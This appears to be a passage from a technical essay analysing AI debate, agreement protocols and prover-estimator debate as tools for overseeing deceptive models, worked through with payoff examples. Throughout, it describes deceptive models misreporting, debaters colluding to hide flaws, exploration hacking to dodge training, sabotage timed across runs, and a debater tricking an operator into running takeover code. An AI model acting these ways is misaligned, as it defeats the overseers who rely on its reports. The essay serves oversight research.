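Random and deceptive errors differ mainly in how they relate to the truth, rather than in size. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth, so a human who heard a hundred noisy estimates of the same quantity could average most of the noise away. The deceptive model exaggerates whenever it knows the program is flawed and never when it knows the program is sound, so a hundred reports of "1" about a flawed program still average 1. Even random noise is a problem for Nayebi's result unless its distribution has a bounded derivative, which rules out uniform noise. The paper leaves richer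 kinds of obfuscation for future work, including models that learn to hide messages inside ordinary text.

### Agreement is not correctness

Honest agents can also agree on something false, because a common prior makes agreement easier to reach without making the prior accurate. Suppose two reviewers both believe that module 8 can't be flawed. Once they have checked the other seven modules, they agree that the program is certainly sound, even if module 8 is flawed.

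Shared ignorance also produces agreement. If neither the human judge nor the model can detect flaws, both start with an estimate of 1/2, so they agree exactly before exchanging any messages, and the judge is no better off than without the model.

Close estimates can also lead to opposite decisions. If the judge approves any program that is more likely sound than not, estimates of 0.48 and 0.52 lead to different verdicts. Nayebi addresses this by allowing the objective to be an indicator of the best action, so that the agents have to agree about what to do.

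*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2025) requires each party's estimates to be calibrated against the truth, but doesn't require perfect Bayesian reasoning. Calibration means roughly that, of the programs a party rates 80% likely to be sound, about 80% are. In Nayebi's comparison, this approach needs no common prior and works for agents with limited computing power, but it doesn't cover several objectives or noisy messages and has no lower bounds. Nayebi regards it as one more protocol that fits within the general framework.

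For a deceptive model, calibration is a more useful requirement than Bayesian rationality because an overseer can test it. The model in the example announces 1 for every program, and half of those programs are flawed, so it fails the test badly. But to run the test, the overseer has to find out which programs were flawed. That may be easy if users eventually report crashes, but if the judge can open only one module in eight and the flaws cause no visible failures, the overseer will learn about too few of them to test calibration.

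Calibration doesn't require a model to reveal what it has found, either. A model that has located every flaw but outputs 1/2 for every program is still perfectly calibrated, since half the programs are sound. The human, who also starts at 1/2, agrees with it immediately.

### A best case without an adversary

Nayebi presents the framework as a best case, with fully rational agents, reliable delivery of messages and no outside adversary, and doesn't claim that it describes agents who lie. Nayebi argues that if alignment is inefficient even under these conditions, strategic misreporting can only make it harder. In the talk *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) drew a practical rule from this argument, which is that if an approach is inefficient with ideal agents, developers should avoid it with malfunctioning or uncooperative ones.

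The lower bounds on the number of bits needed to reach agreement still hold when a model is deceptive. A protocol that has to work whether or not the agents are honest must also work when they are honest, so it needs at least as many bits as one that only has to work for honest agents.

The upper bounds don't cover deceptive models, because they count the messages that honest agents need. If a model always announces 1, no number of messages is enough. The paper's conclusion that its results "justify cautious optimism" about alignment rests on these upper bounds, so it doesn't cover deceptive models either. The paper also says its section on limited agents shows that strategic behaviour can add to the difficulty, but the theorems in that section deal with limited computing power and random noise, not with a sender that chooses its message to serve an aim.

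It is less clear that the lower bounds limit debate, because debate aims at a correct verdict and doesn't need anyone's expectations to match. Applying a lower bound to debate would require showing that any procedure that gives the judge the right verdict could also bring the agents into agreement, which it couldn't if the losing debater remained unconvinced.

The general bound would be small anyway. For one question, two debaters and a judge, it is on the order of 9 log(1/ε) bits and doesn't increase with the number of states.

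The bound that does increase with the number of states assumes that no single bit changes a likelihood by more than a fixed factor. A good opponent in debate violates this assumption. It always names the module with the flaw, so it says "module 5" with probability 1 if the flaw is there and probability 0 if the flaw is in module 3, and no fixed factor bounds the ratio between these. Such abrupt messages reduce the judge's work. The judge can safely change its beliefs this much after a few bits because it then opens the module and checks.

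The warning about long lists of objectives does apply to debate. If a judge needs verdicts on M unrelated yes-or-no questions that only the models can answer, the judge must receive at least about M bits, whether the models cooperate or compete.

Adding another agent has different effects in the two settings. In Nayebi's lower bound, going from two agents to three multiplies the bound by 9/4. In the eight-module program, the third participant is the opponent, which reduces wrong approvals to zero even though it makes false accusations. Strategic misreporting therefore makes the problem harder if honest agents become dishonest and nothing else changes, but a developer who already has one deceptive model can make the problem much easier by adding a second with the opposite payoff.

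The unified description preserves the part of each proposal that concerns information, such as who knows what, whether the participants start from the same prior, and how many bits they must exchange. A developer can use these results regardless of the models' payoffs. The description omits each proposal's reason for believing a message. In assistance games and amplification that reason is a shared aim, and in debate it is the opponent's gain from exposing a lie.

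The omission has a measurable effect in the example. The opponent could be replaced with a second model whose goal is also to get the program approved, and which names a sound module whenever there is a flaw. This would not change the number of objectives or agents, the tolerances, the states or the priors, so every bound in the framework would stay the same. But if the judge still opened the module that the second model named, wrong approvals would rise from zero to 1/2, the same rate that a colluding predictor produced in amplification.

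## Debate when the payoffs do not sum to zero

Debaters whose payoffs are opposed under the rules can still have overlapping incentives in practice. The developer may add a reward that both debaters can earn, or the debaters may share a goal that nobody assigned to them. When deciding whether to approve a program, a judge gets no help from a second model whose goal is to get it approved, even if the rules still reward that model for winning the debate.

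### Well-meant changes to the rewards

Some defenders of debate think it works only if the debaters' interests don't overlap at all. In their view, the second debater's job is to point out flaws that the human would miss. The first debater can then reply, because some apparent flaws aren't real and this favours the second debater.

For this to work, the second debater must benefit from exposing a real flaw. Penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive, or rewarding both when both make good proposals, can weaken that incentive, even though these changes would improve most discussions between people.

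Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. If it keeps quiet, it wins half the time. If it raises the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge ends up confused, and otherwise it wins 55% of the time. When a confused judge tosses a coin, raising the flaw gives the debater

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545,

so it speaks up. When an inconclusive debate counts as a loss for both sides, it gets only

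0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495,

so it keeps quiet. A rule against confusing the judge has hidden the fatal flaw.

Rewarding the debaters when both proposals are good has a similar effect, because a debater that attacks its opponent's proposal may lose its own share of the reward. The defenders suggest imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and asking whether a new rule would give them a conflict of interest. Their argument covers only debates meant to check an answer. A penalty for confusion might be fine if the purpose is to improve the judge's reasoning.

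Critics reply that a developer can't be sure that the models' payoffs will be opposed. In training, a win might always involve a human finger pressing a button and a current flowing through a wire. One model might come to value the finger near the button, while its opponent comes to value the absence of current. Both can get what they value by persuading the human to disconnect the button and then press it.

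Two models with exactly opposed aims can still cooperate if they disagree about facts. For example, someone who believes a chocolate is poisoned will gladly give it to an enemy who believes it is safe, and the enemy will gladly eat it. Using two copies of one model removes most such disagreements but makes the models more likely to share an aim.

### How much shared interest is too much

Suppose each debater values winning at 1 and approval of the program at b. The value b could be a bonus that the developer pays both debaters, or it could come from an aim they picked up in training. If the program is flawed, the payoffs are:

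| Verdict | First debater | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects the program | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge approves the program | 1 + b | b | 1 + 2b |

The total is the same in both rows only if b is 0. If the opponent names the flawed module, the judge rejects the program and the opponent gets 1. If it says nothing, the judge opens a module at random and finds the flaw one time in eight, so the opponent averages

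1/8 + 7b/8.

Silence is therefore better for the opponent than exposing the flaw only if b is above 1. The opponent could also deliberately name a sound module, which guarantees approval and gives it b. This too is better than exposing the flaw only if b is above 1, and in that case it is also better than silence. So the rate of wrong approvals is 0 when b is below 1 and 1/2 when b is above 1.

In this example, the defenders ask for more than debate needs. At b = 0.9 the payoffs are far from zero-sum, but the opponent still exposes every flaw. When there are only two possible verdicts, the debaters just need to prefer different ones, because their payoffs can then be rescaled into a zero-sum game without changing what either should do.

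A third outcome makes the debate more fragile. Say that naming the flaw confuses the judge with probability r, and that a confused judge withholds approval and pays neither debater. Exposing the flaw is then worth 1 − r, and silence pays if

b > 1 − 8r/7.

With r = 0.1, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.89.

A bigger prize for winning would not solve the problem in the original example. Silence is the opponent's better option only when b exceeds W, the value of winning to the opponent. The model in that example has no goal except approval, so W is 0 however large the prize is.

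### Bargains between debaters

The threshold of 1 applies to an opponent that makes up its mind alone, in a single debate. Two copies of one model might do better by cooperating over many debates. Suppose they swap roles at random and every program is flawed. If they always expose flaws, each averages 1/2 per debate. If the opponent always points the judge to a sound module, each averages

(1 + b + b)/2 = 1/2 + b.

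Such a pact benefits both copies if b is above zero, however small. They have nothing to gain only when b = 0. This is a much better argument for exactly zero-sum payoffs than the single debate provides.

Each copy still has a reason to cheat. An opponent that breaks the pact gains 1 − b immediately, but if its partner exposes every flaw from then on, it loses an average of b in each later debate. If each debate counts γ times as much as the one before, the pact can last when

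bγ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1 − b,

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1 − b. With b = 0.1, the copies need a γ of at least 0.9. So a slight shared interest is enough for patient debaters who can tell when the other has cheated.

Keeping debaters from learning about earlier debates would make such a pact harder to enforce. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another.

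*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion against humans as a clear failure mode of debate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats colluding debaters as one collective agent with its own objective, and offers a way to rule out such an agent under certain conditions. In the example, the collective agent would care about the total column, so it would prefer approval whenever b is above zero.

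A debater may not need a partner to pursue another aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) finds that a correct verdict does not constrain what else a debater pursues through its choice of arguments.

### Winning by acting outside the debate

Michael Cohen has a different worry, which remains even if the payoffs are exactly opposed. In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, he points out that a debater could win by tricking the human operator into running code that takes over the world, replaces the operator and declares that debater the winner. The game would still be zero-sum because the other debater would lose, but the harm would fall on people whose interests aren't part of either debater's payoff.

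Cohen doesn't find an opponent very reassuring if both debaters are pushing the operator towards something dangerous. He compares them to two equally good basketball players shooting at one hoop from opposite sides. Their balls may collide and bounce away, but if both keep shooting, someone will probably score. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since a debater can also win by warning the operator about the other's trick. But it holds if the warning comes with a request to run some other piece of code.

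Cohen thinks the danger depends on how far ahead a debater plans. A chatbot that optimizes only for the human's next reply is probably harmless, but one that optimizes for a long series of replies might not be. Developers could start with very short debates and lengthen them until they become useful, but the dangerous length may vary with the topic. Cohen would rather put the human judge in a sealed room and end the debate as soon as the judge leaves. Any code the judge runs afterwards can't affect the result, so a debater whose only goal is to win has no reason to ask for it.

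One commenter objected that a safe debate is of little use unless its honest answers are as good as those a malicious system could give. The commenter also argued that if a developer's AI could kill the developer to win a debate, someone else's AI would probably have done so already. Cohen thought the leading project might be months ahead of its rivals, in which case careful conditions inside the laboratory would matter a good deal.

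The sealed room is designed for debaters whose goal is to win the debate. If a debater's goal is to get a flawed program approved, its payoff comes after the judge has left the room and somebody runs the program.

### Competing advisers who partly share the user's aim

Some researchers would have debaters cooperate instead of compete. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) defines a collaborative debate in which each debater's payoff is how much its message reduces uncertainty about the answer. This payoff gives both debaters an interest in the truth, so the definition excludes deceptive models by assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) concludes that competition between debaters can be worse for learning than cooperation.

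Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make a weaker assumption. Their advisers can all have the wrong aims, provided that some weighted average of those aims comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of adviser i. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

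| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and state.

One example is a doctor who consults several AI advisers, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every adviser aims for the patient's recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug. A prescription that benefits one sponsor means a lost sale for the others, so the biases cancel out when averaged across the advisers. This argument is weaker when the patient needs no drug, because every adviser then has some incentive to recommend one.

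Suppose two advisers for the eight-module program each value a correct decision at 1. One also gains 2 whenever the judge approves, and the other gains 2 whenever the judge rejects.

| Program and verdict | Adviser favouring approval | Adviser favouring rejection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, approved | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sound, rejected | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Flawed, approved | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Flawed, rejected | 1 | 3 | 2 |

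The judge couldn't trust either adviser alone, since one always prefers "approved" and the other "rejected". Their payoffs aren't zero-sum, because they add up to 4 when the judge is right and 2 when the judge is wrong. The average of their payoffs is the judge's payoff plus 1, so it satisfies the condition with ε = 0.

If neither adviser says anything useful and the judge approves every program, the adviser favouring rejection gets an average payoff of 1/2. If that adviser started reporting honestly, the judge would always decide correctly and the adviser would average 2, so it has a reason to switch. The adviser favouring approval would have the same reason to switch if the judge rejected every program instead.

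The general proof extends this argument to show that, at an equilibrium, the judge does at least as well as with an honest adviser, provided the judge would do equally well whichever adviser became honest. If the judge were doing worse, a switch to honesty by either adviser would raise the judge's payoff, and with it the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs. But neither adviser gains by switching at an equilibrium, so that average can't rise. If the average matches the judge's payoff only to within ε, the judge can lose at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser.

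These two advisers also cannot both gain from a pact at the judge's expense, because their combined payoff is highest when the judge is right. In the debate with a shared interest in approval, the combined payoff was highest when the flawed program was approved. Which outcome gives the highest combined payoff seems to matter more than whether the payoffs sum to a constant. With more than two advisers, some might still gain from a pact at the others' expense. The theorem does not rule this out, because it considers only advisers that change strategy alone.

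The theorem also requires the user to know how each adviser responds and to draw the right conclusions from what it says. The advisers must commit to their behaviour in advance, much as a developer does by releasing a model with fixed weights. An honest adviser must also be able to lead the user to the best action. Collina and colleagues drop this last requirement in a version where the user evaluates all the advisers and then consults only the best one. Such an evaluation is realistic for a doctor who sees which patients recover, but much less so for a judge who never finds out which approved programs were flawed.

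In a test of the assumption about averages, a language model scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, and its scores served as the user's preferences. Rewording the prompt 100 times produced 100 imperfect advisers. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single adviser. For film ratings, with real viewers' average scores as the target, the reduction was about 71%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. The results were similar when the advisers were based on distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. None of these advisers had a hidden aim, so the test shows that different errors can cancel out, which is more plausible than different deceptions cancelling out.

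The advisers' errors must also differ. Collina and colleagues prove that if advisers' payoffs are independent random draws centred on the user's, a large enough group of advisers will satisfy the condition. For nine states, two actions and ε = 0.1, their formula requires 329 advisers for 95% confidence. Making 329 copies of one model wouldn't help, because they would all have the same payoffs. If every adviser's payoff depends only on approval, the smallest possible ε is 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

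The result also gives no useful guarantee for the original debate, in which one model is rewarded for approval, the other for rejection, and neither for being right. The smallest ε is then 1/2, so the permitted loss of 2ε covers the whole range of the judge's payoff. That debate still eliminates wrong approvals, because the judge can open the module that the opponent names. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for good advice.

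### Rewards that correct unknown biases

In that theory, the advisers' aims are common knowledge. The preliminary paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) allows for AI agents whose aims the designer doesn't know. These agents act instead of advising, but one example shows what competition can do about a hidden bias.

Two agents each choose a number, and the human wants both numbers to equal θ, which only the agents can see. Each agent has a private bias, the amount by which it prefers to miss θ. The human doesn't know either bias but knows a curve that links them. Along this curve, a larger upward bias in one agent always goes with a larger downward bias in the other. The designer makes each agent's reward depend on the difference between the two numbers, which reveals both biases and lets the reward correct for them.

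Suppose one agent wants to overshoot θ by 3 and the other wants to undershoot it by 3. Without the mechanism, they would choose θ + 3 and θ − 3. The mechanism's setting η controls how much disagreement remains. At η = 0.1, they choose θ + 0.3 and θ − 0.3, which reduces the human's loss, the sum of squared errors, from 18 to 0.18. The added rewards don't sum to zero, and the agents must value them enough to offset their biases.

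Bergemann and colleagues note that the mechanism can no longer achieve the ideal result if the biases can take any value. Two copies of one model are an especially bad case. If both want to overshoot by 3, they both choose θ + 3 under the same equations. The mechanism treats their perfect agreement as an absence of bias and corrects nothing.

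## Prover-estimator debate and objections that cannot be located

Exactly opposed payoffs give a debater a reason to expose a flaw, but they don't help it find one. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Changing the rules solved several problems, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated, and it can win even when the debaters' payoffs add up to zero.

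### One false claim among eight

A quick test shows that the unfactored number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the possible factors up to that limit into eight ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The debater chooses the boundaries so that, as far as anyone can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges.

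The opponent has run the test, so it knows that one of the eight claims is false. It can't tell which without factoring the number, so it has to guess, with a one in eight chance of being right. The first debater then splits the chosen range into eight smaller ones, and the opponent guesses again. After ten rounds, the chance that it has guessed right every time is about one in a billion. The judge therefore almost always checks a range that contains no factor, and the first debater wins despite lying. The payoffs are the same as in the debate about primes below 100, where the opponent could lead the judge to the error because it could count primes. Here the opponent loses because it doesn't know where the error is.

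An opponent is in the same position if it can tell that the eight-module program is broken but not where. This is why wrong approvals return to 7/16 when q is 1/8.

The judge can't believe an opponent that says there is a flaw somewhere, because the opponent gains from every rejection and would say the same about a sound program. In the RSA debate, an honest debater can offer a proof that the test is reliable, but the liar can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it doesn't know which. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

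Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors. They were more worried about the physics problems in their tests, such as one about a ball on a string. For every problem they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't tell apart from an honest one. To do this, the dishonest debater supports an answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

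The honest arguments were also long and delicate. Two of them reached about 30 claims each with less than half the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of 96% and roughly 100%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post points out that amplification has an equivalent weakness. A question may split into subquestions that the copies can't answer, and the human can't always tell a good split from a bad one without working through the whole tree. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making a debater write out its argument in full, so it can't handle arguments that are too long to write out.

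### The order of play

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits claims into smaller ones. The estimator only states probabilities, so it can express doubt without having to say where the flaw is. For the eight-module program, the debate goes like this:

1. The prover says whether the program is sound, and the estimator states the probability that it is.
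2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into eight, one for each module.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the eight claims together. For example, it can say that exactly one module is flawed and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. The prover picks one module and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
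5. The judge inspects that module. In a longer debate, the prover would keep splitting claims until the judge could check one directly.

Prover-estimator debate lets the prover choose which claim to pursue, a choice the original debate gave to the opponent. The prover also has to show that the estimator is wrong.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover first earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. After the split, the prover gains the gap between that first probability and the one the new estimates imply if it named the right direction, and loses the gap if it didn't. The last reward works the same way, with the judge's finding in place of the new estimates. The stakes increase at each stage, from 1/64 to 1/8 to 1 in this example.

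Suppose the program is flawed, neither model knows where, and the prover claims that it is sound. The estimator gives soundness a probability of 0 and spreads its doubt evenly, so each module is sound with probability 7/8. The prover gets no opening payment, and there is no gap to exploit after the split. It picks a module and says that 7/8 is too low. If the judge finds the module sound, the prover gains 1/8, and if the judge finds the flaw, it loses 7/8. On average it gets

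7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

Betting in the other direction also averages 0. In the original debate, the same lie would have won seven times in eight.

If the program is sound and both models say so, the prover gets 1/64. An estimator that falsely calls the program flawed does worse. If it spreads its doubt evenly, the prover picks any module, says 7/8 is too low, and gains 1/8 when the judge finds nothing wrong. If the estimator instead calls every module sound, it contradicts its first estimate, and the prover gains 1/8 for the contradiction.

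So the prover earns at least 1/64 for correctly calling a program sound and nothing for calling a flawed one sound. With a single inspection, the judge still misses the flaw seven times in eight, so the new rules don't improve any one verdict. They reduce wrong approvals only if the prover learns in training to stop making the false claim.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee requires arguments that don't depend too precisely on any one part. Suppose the estimates allow each smaller claim to be wrong with probability at most e. An argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors go together, the main claim comes out wrong with probability at most

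ρe.

The claim "all eight modules are sound" has a ρ of 8, because eight separate doubts can add up. The claim "at least five of these eight tests pass" has a ρ of only 2 when all eight pass, because four tests have to fail at once to overturn it.

The theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument, it can secure an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With ρ = 8 and one split, this is the 1/64 in the example. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits its average payoff to

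Pr(the prover's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by computing more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then look at what happens in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best reply. The prover commits first, because the proof builds the estimator's reply out of the prover's own strategy. If the prover is wrong in a fraction γ of cases, its payoff can't be much more than (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹. Honesty would earn close to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so a prover that errs often would gain by switching. When the various approximations are all small enough, the prover is right with probability above

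1 − 5ε,

where ε is the tolerance set for them. At ε = 0.01, that is more than 95% of the time. The guarantee is an average over many questions and doesn't cover any particular one.

The estimator may need a lot of computation, because the bound on its size contains a factor of 8 to the power of the number of claims per split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about 17 million for eight. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give developers a way to train one.

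The estimator must also know about as much as the prover. If only the prover knew that the flaw was in module 5, it could pick any other module, say that 7/8 was too low, and gain 1/8 every time, and the judge would never see the flaw. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an informal summary of an earlier version, Irving agrees that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. He suggests using similar models and letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context.

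### Where stability fails

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but says in the same comments that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Those examples were hard because a protocol had to accept honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. Rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is much easier, and the new protocol does something close to this when an argument is unstable. The prover then can't count on a reward for telling the truth, so developers lose useful answers, but the prover still gains nothing by lying.

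The protocol gains little on a delicate claim such as "All eight modules are sound." The prover's advantage from honesty is 1/64, whereas in an ordinary debate against an opponent that picked a module at random, lying would already lose the prover 1/8 of a win on average. Splitting the program into halves three times lowers ρ to 2 and raises the advantage to 1/2⁴, or 1/16, still less than 1/8. The difference between stable and unstable arguments becomes much larger in longer debates, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is on the order of ρᵈ. With ten splits, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 2 and about a billion when ρ is 8.

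Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one bad step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical claims and using their protocol for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. For software, the prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one hardly matters. But this changes the claim, because every test could miss a flaw that appears only on one rare input.

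Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. A judge may find it hard to tell whether evidence is independent, and eight tests that all miss the same problems are little better than one. The result also used an earlier definition of stability. According to the 2026 revision, that definition led to an error in the main theorem, and the new definition corrects it by limiting how far off the probability of each claim can be, rather than its probability given other claims.

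### From the equilibrium to a trained model

A theorem about equilibrium is useful to a developer only if training reaches that equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns a model that does AI research inside a company. The model works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the datacentre. One danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

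The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
- A model playing those strategies gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays small while the model is in use.
- This many errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The main threat to the claim about training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. Suppose the opponent in an ordinary debate would rather see programs approved, and names the flawed module only once in a million debates. Naming it would win the debate, but reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model does. The first reward would come after about a million debates, and until then the flat results would look to the developer like those of a model that had finished learning.

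Prover-estimator debate has the same difficulty. In principle, the prover's average payoff shows whether training has worked, but payoffs alone don't reveal collusion. Suppose the estimator goes along with a lie by giving a flawed program and all its modules a probability of 1. The prover gets the opening reward of 1/64 and then says that every estimate is about right. An honest pair gets exactly the same payoff on a sound program.

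Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards. One idea is to keep training the estimator while the prover's strategy stays fixed. If the prover's payoff then drops, one of the models had been missing reward. In the example, an estimator that learned to spread its doubt would cut the payoff on flawed programs from 1/64 to 0. The test fails if the estimator also avoids exploring during the extra training, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. They still prefer this problem to detecting deceptive aims, because missed reward is easier to define. Training could also get stuck for ordinary reasons. Their evidence that it can find the equilibrium in reasonable time comes from much simpler games than those between neural networks.

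The claim about wrong answers depends on the judge as well as the rules. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a systematic bias repeatedly rewards the wrong answer. Most verdicts would come from a model that imitates human judges, and its verdicts could differ from theirs. A prover might also use a word in different senses in different claims, and a judge who sees only one of them wouldn't notice.

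To keep the model honest once it is in use, Buhl and colleagues would continue the debates, checking every answer and retraining the model at short intervals. The developer would also put the finished research paper through several debates and discard it if it failed any of them.

The claim about harm depends partly on how bad actions are spread across runs. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, only about 0.3% of runs contain that many. But a deceptive model can choose when to misbehave. If it takes no bad actions in half its runs and 20 in each of the others, the average is still 1%, but it sabotages half its runs. Buhl and colleagues assume that each bad action does as much harm as possible, and they rely on resets to stop the model from coordinating across runs. They admit that copies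 of one system might coordinate without communicating. If a few bad actions could be disastrous, this part of the argument fails, and so does the reliance on retraining.

They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally, because these tend to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The objection only partly applies to this sketch, which includes continued checks and retraining after deployment.

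### Debaters that have to learn how the judge decides

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. They face a series of questions and see the judge's verdicts, but never the correct answers.

In one example, the debaters get the same yes-or-no question T times. The first debater can use a strong argument, which leads the judge to the right answer whatever the opponent says, or a weak one, which lets the opponent decide the verdict. It doesn't know which is which. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the opponent always agrees, the judge confirms the wrong answer, and the first debater has no reason to change it. On average, the debate then gives the wrong answer in at least T/4 rounds, although the first debater loses at most 1.5 rounds. If the opponent always disagrees,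 the debate gives the wrong answer in at most 1.5 rounds on average.

An opponent might agree because the developer measures success by the worst case. In that case, the first debater is always right and always uses the strong argument, so the opponent loses every round whatever it does, and all its strategies score the same. The paper proposes counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided, which it calls regret, and proves that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret. An opponent that tried to win each round would still disagree, so the example shows a problem with worst-case measures more than with opposed payoffs.

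The new measure doesn't always help. In a second example, debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. The first debater can answer every question except one, but can't predict which of two arguments will survive a reply. It may therefore lose half its debates through bad luck, and guessing forever at the remaining question doesn't make its worst case any worse. Cooperating debaters learn that answer the first time the question comes up. They do better because both try to reach the right answer, which a deceptive model may not do.

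Even cooperating debaters are sensitive to a judge's mistakes. Let d now be what the paper calls the debate learning dimension, the smallest number of wrong answers that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a perfect judge and without randomizing. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, then on some problems every strategy leads to a number of wrong answers proportional to dk. With d = 10 and a judge who is wrong in 1% of 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 1,000 wrong answers, or 10%. A learner that saw the answers directly, with the same number of errors among them, could bring its error rate close to 1% over a long enough series.

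### Which conditions the payoffs supply

| Condition | Do the payoffs supply it? | Other evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the prover's best strategy | Yes, if arguments are stable, the estimator is well informed and the judge is reliable | Trials of how often stable arguments exist |
| Training finds that strategy | No | Inspection of the models' internal workings, and tests on models deliberately trained to hold back |
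| The judge has no serious systematic bias | No | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
| The model stays honest in use | Only while debates and retraining continue | Checks that retraining is frequent and reaches every copy |
| The remaining errors do little harm | No | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The prover's extra 1/64 reward for honesty gives no incentive to a model whose only goal is to get programs approved. Training on that reward might still change the model's goal, but only if the model gives honest answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

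## Experiments with opposed and unopposed advisers

Researchers test whether an opponent helps a real judge by changing the advisers while keeping the judge and the questions the same. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In trials from 2025 and 2026, people's judgements improved after debates but not after consultancies. Language models acting as judges improved less reliably, and some did worse after a debate than before it.

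### Why consultancy stands in for an adviser with another aim

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In both cases, one model defends its answer and replies to questions, and nobody gains by exposing its mistakes. In a consultancy, a coin toss decides which side the adviser argues, so the side is no evidence of what is true. The adviser tries to be believed whether or not its side is correct, as an adviser with a different aim might.

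Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability t when it is right and f when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

t/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1/2 + (t − f)/2.

The difference t − f is how much more often a consultant wins by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood. It is 0.5 when the judge is 75% accurate and zero at 50%, where an adviser that only wants to be believed has no reason to be honest. In a debate, a judge with accuracy A sides with the true answer with probability A and the false one with probability 1 − A, so defending the truth raises a debater's chance of winning by 2A − 1, the same as in a consultancy with that accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) scores protocols by a difference of this kind, comparing a model's scores when it argues for each side in separate runs.

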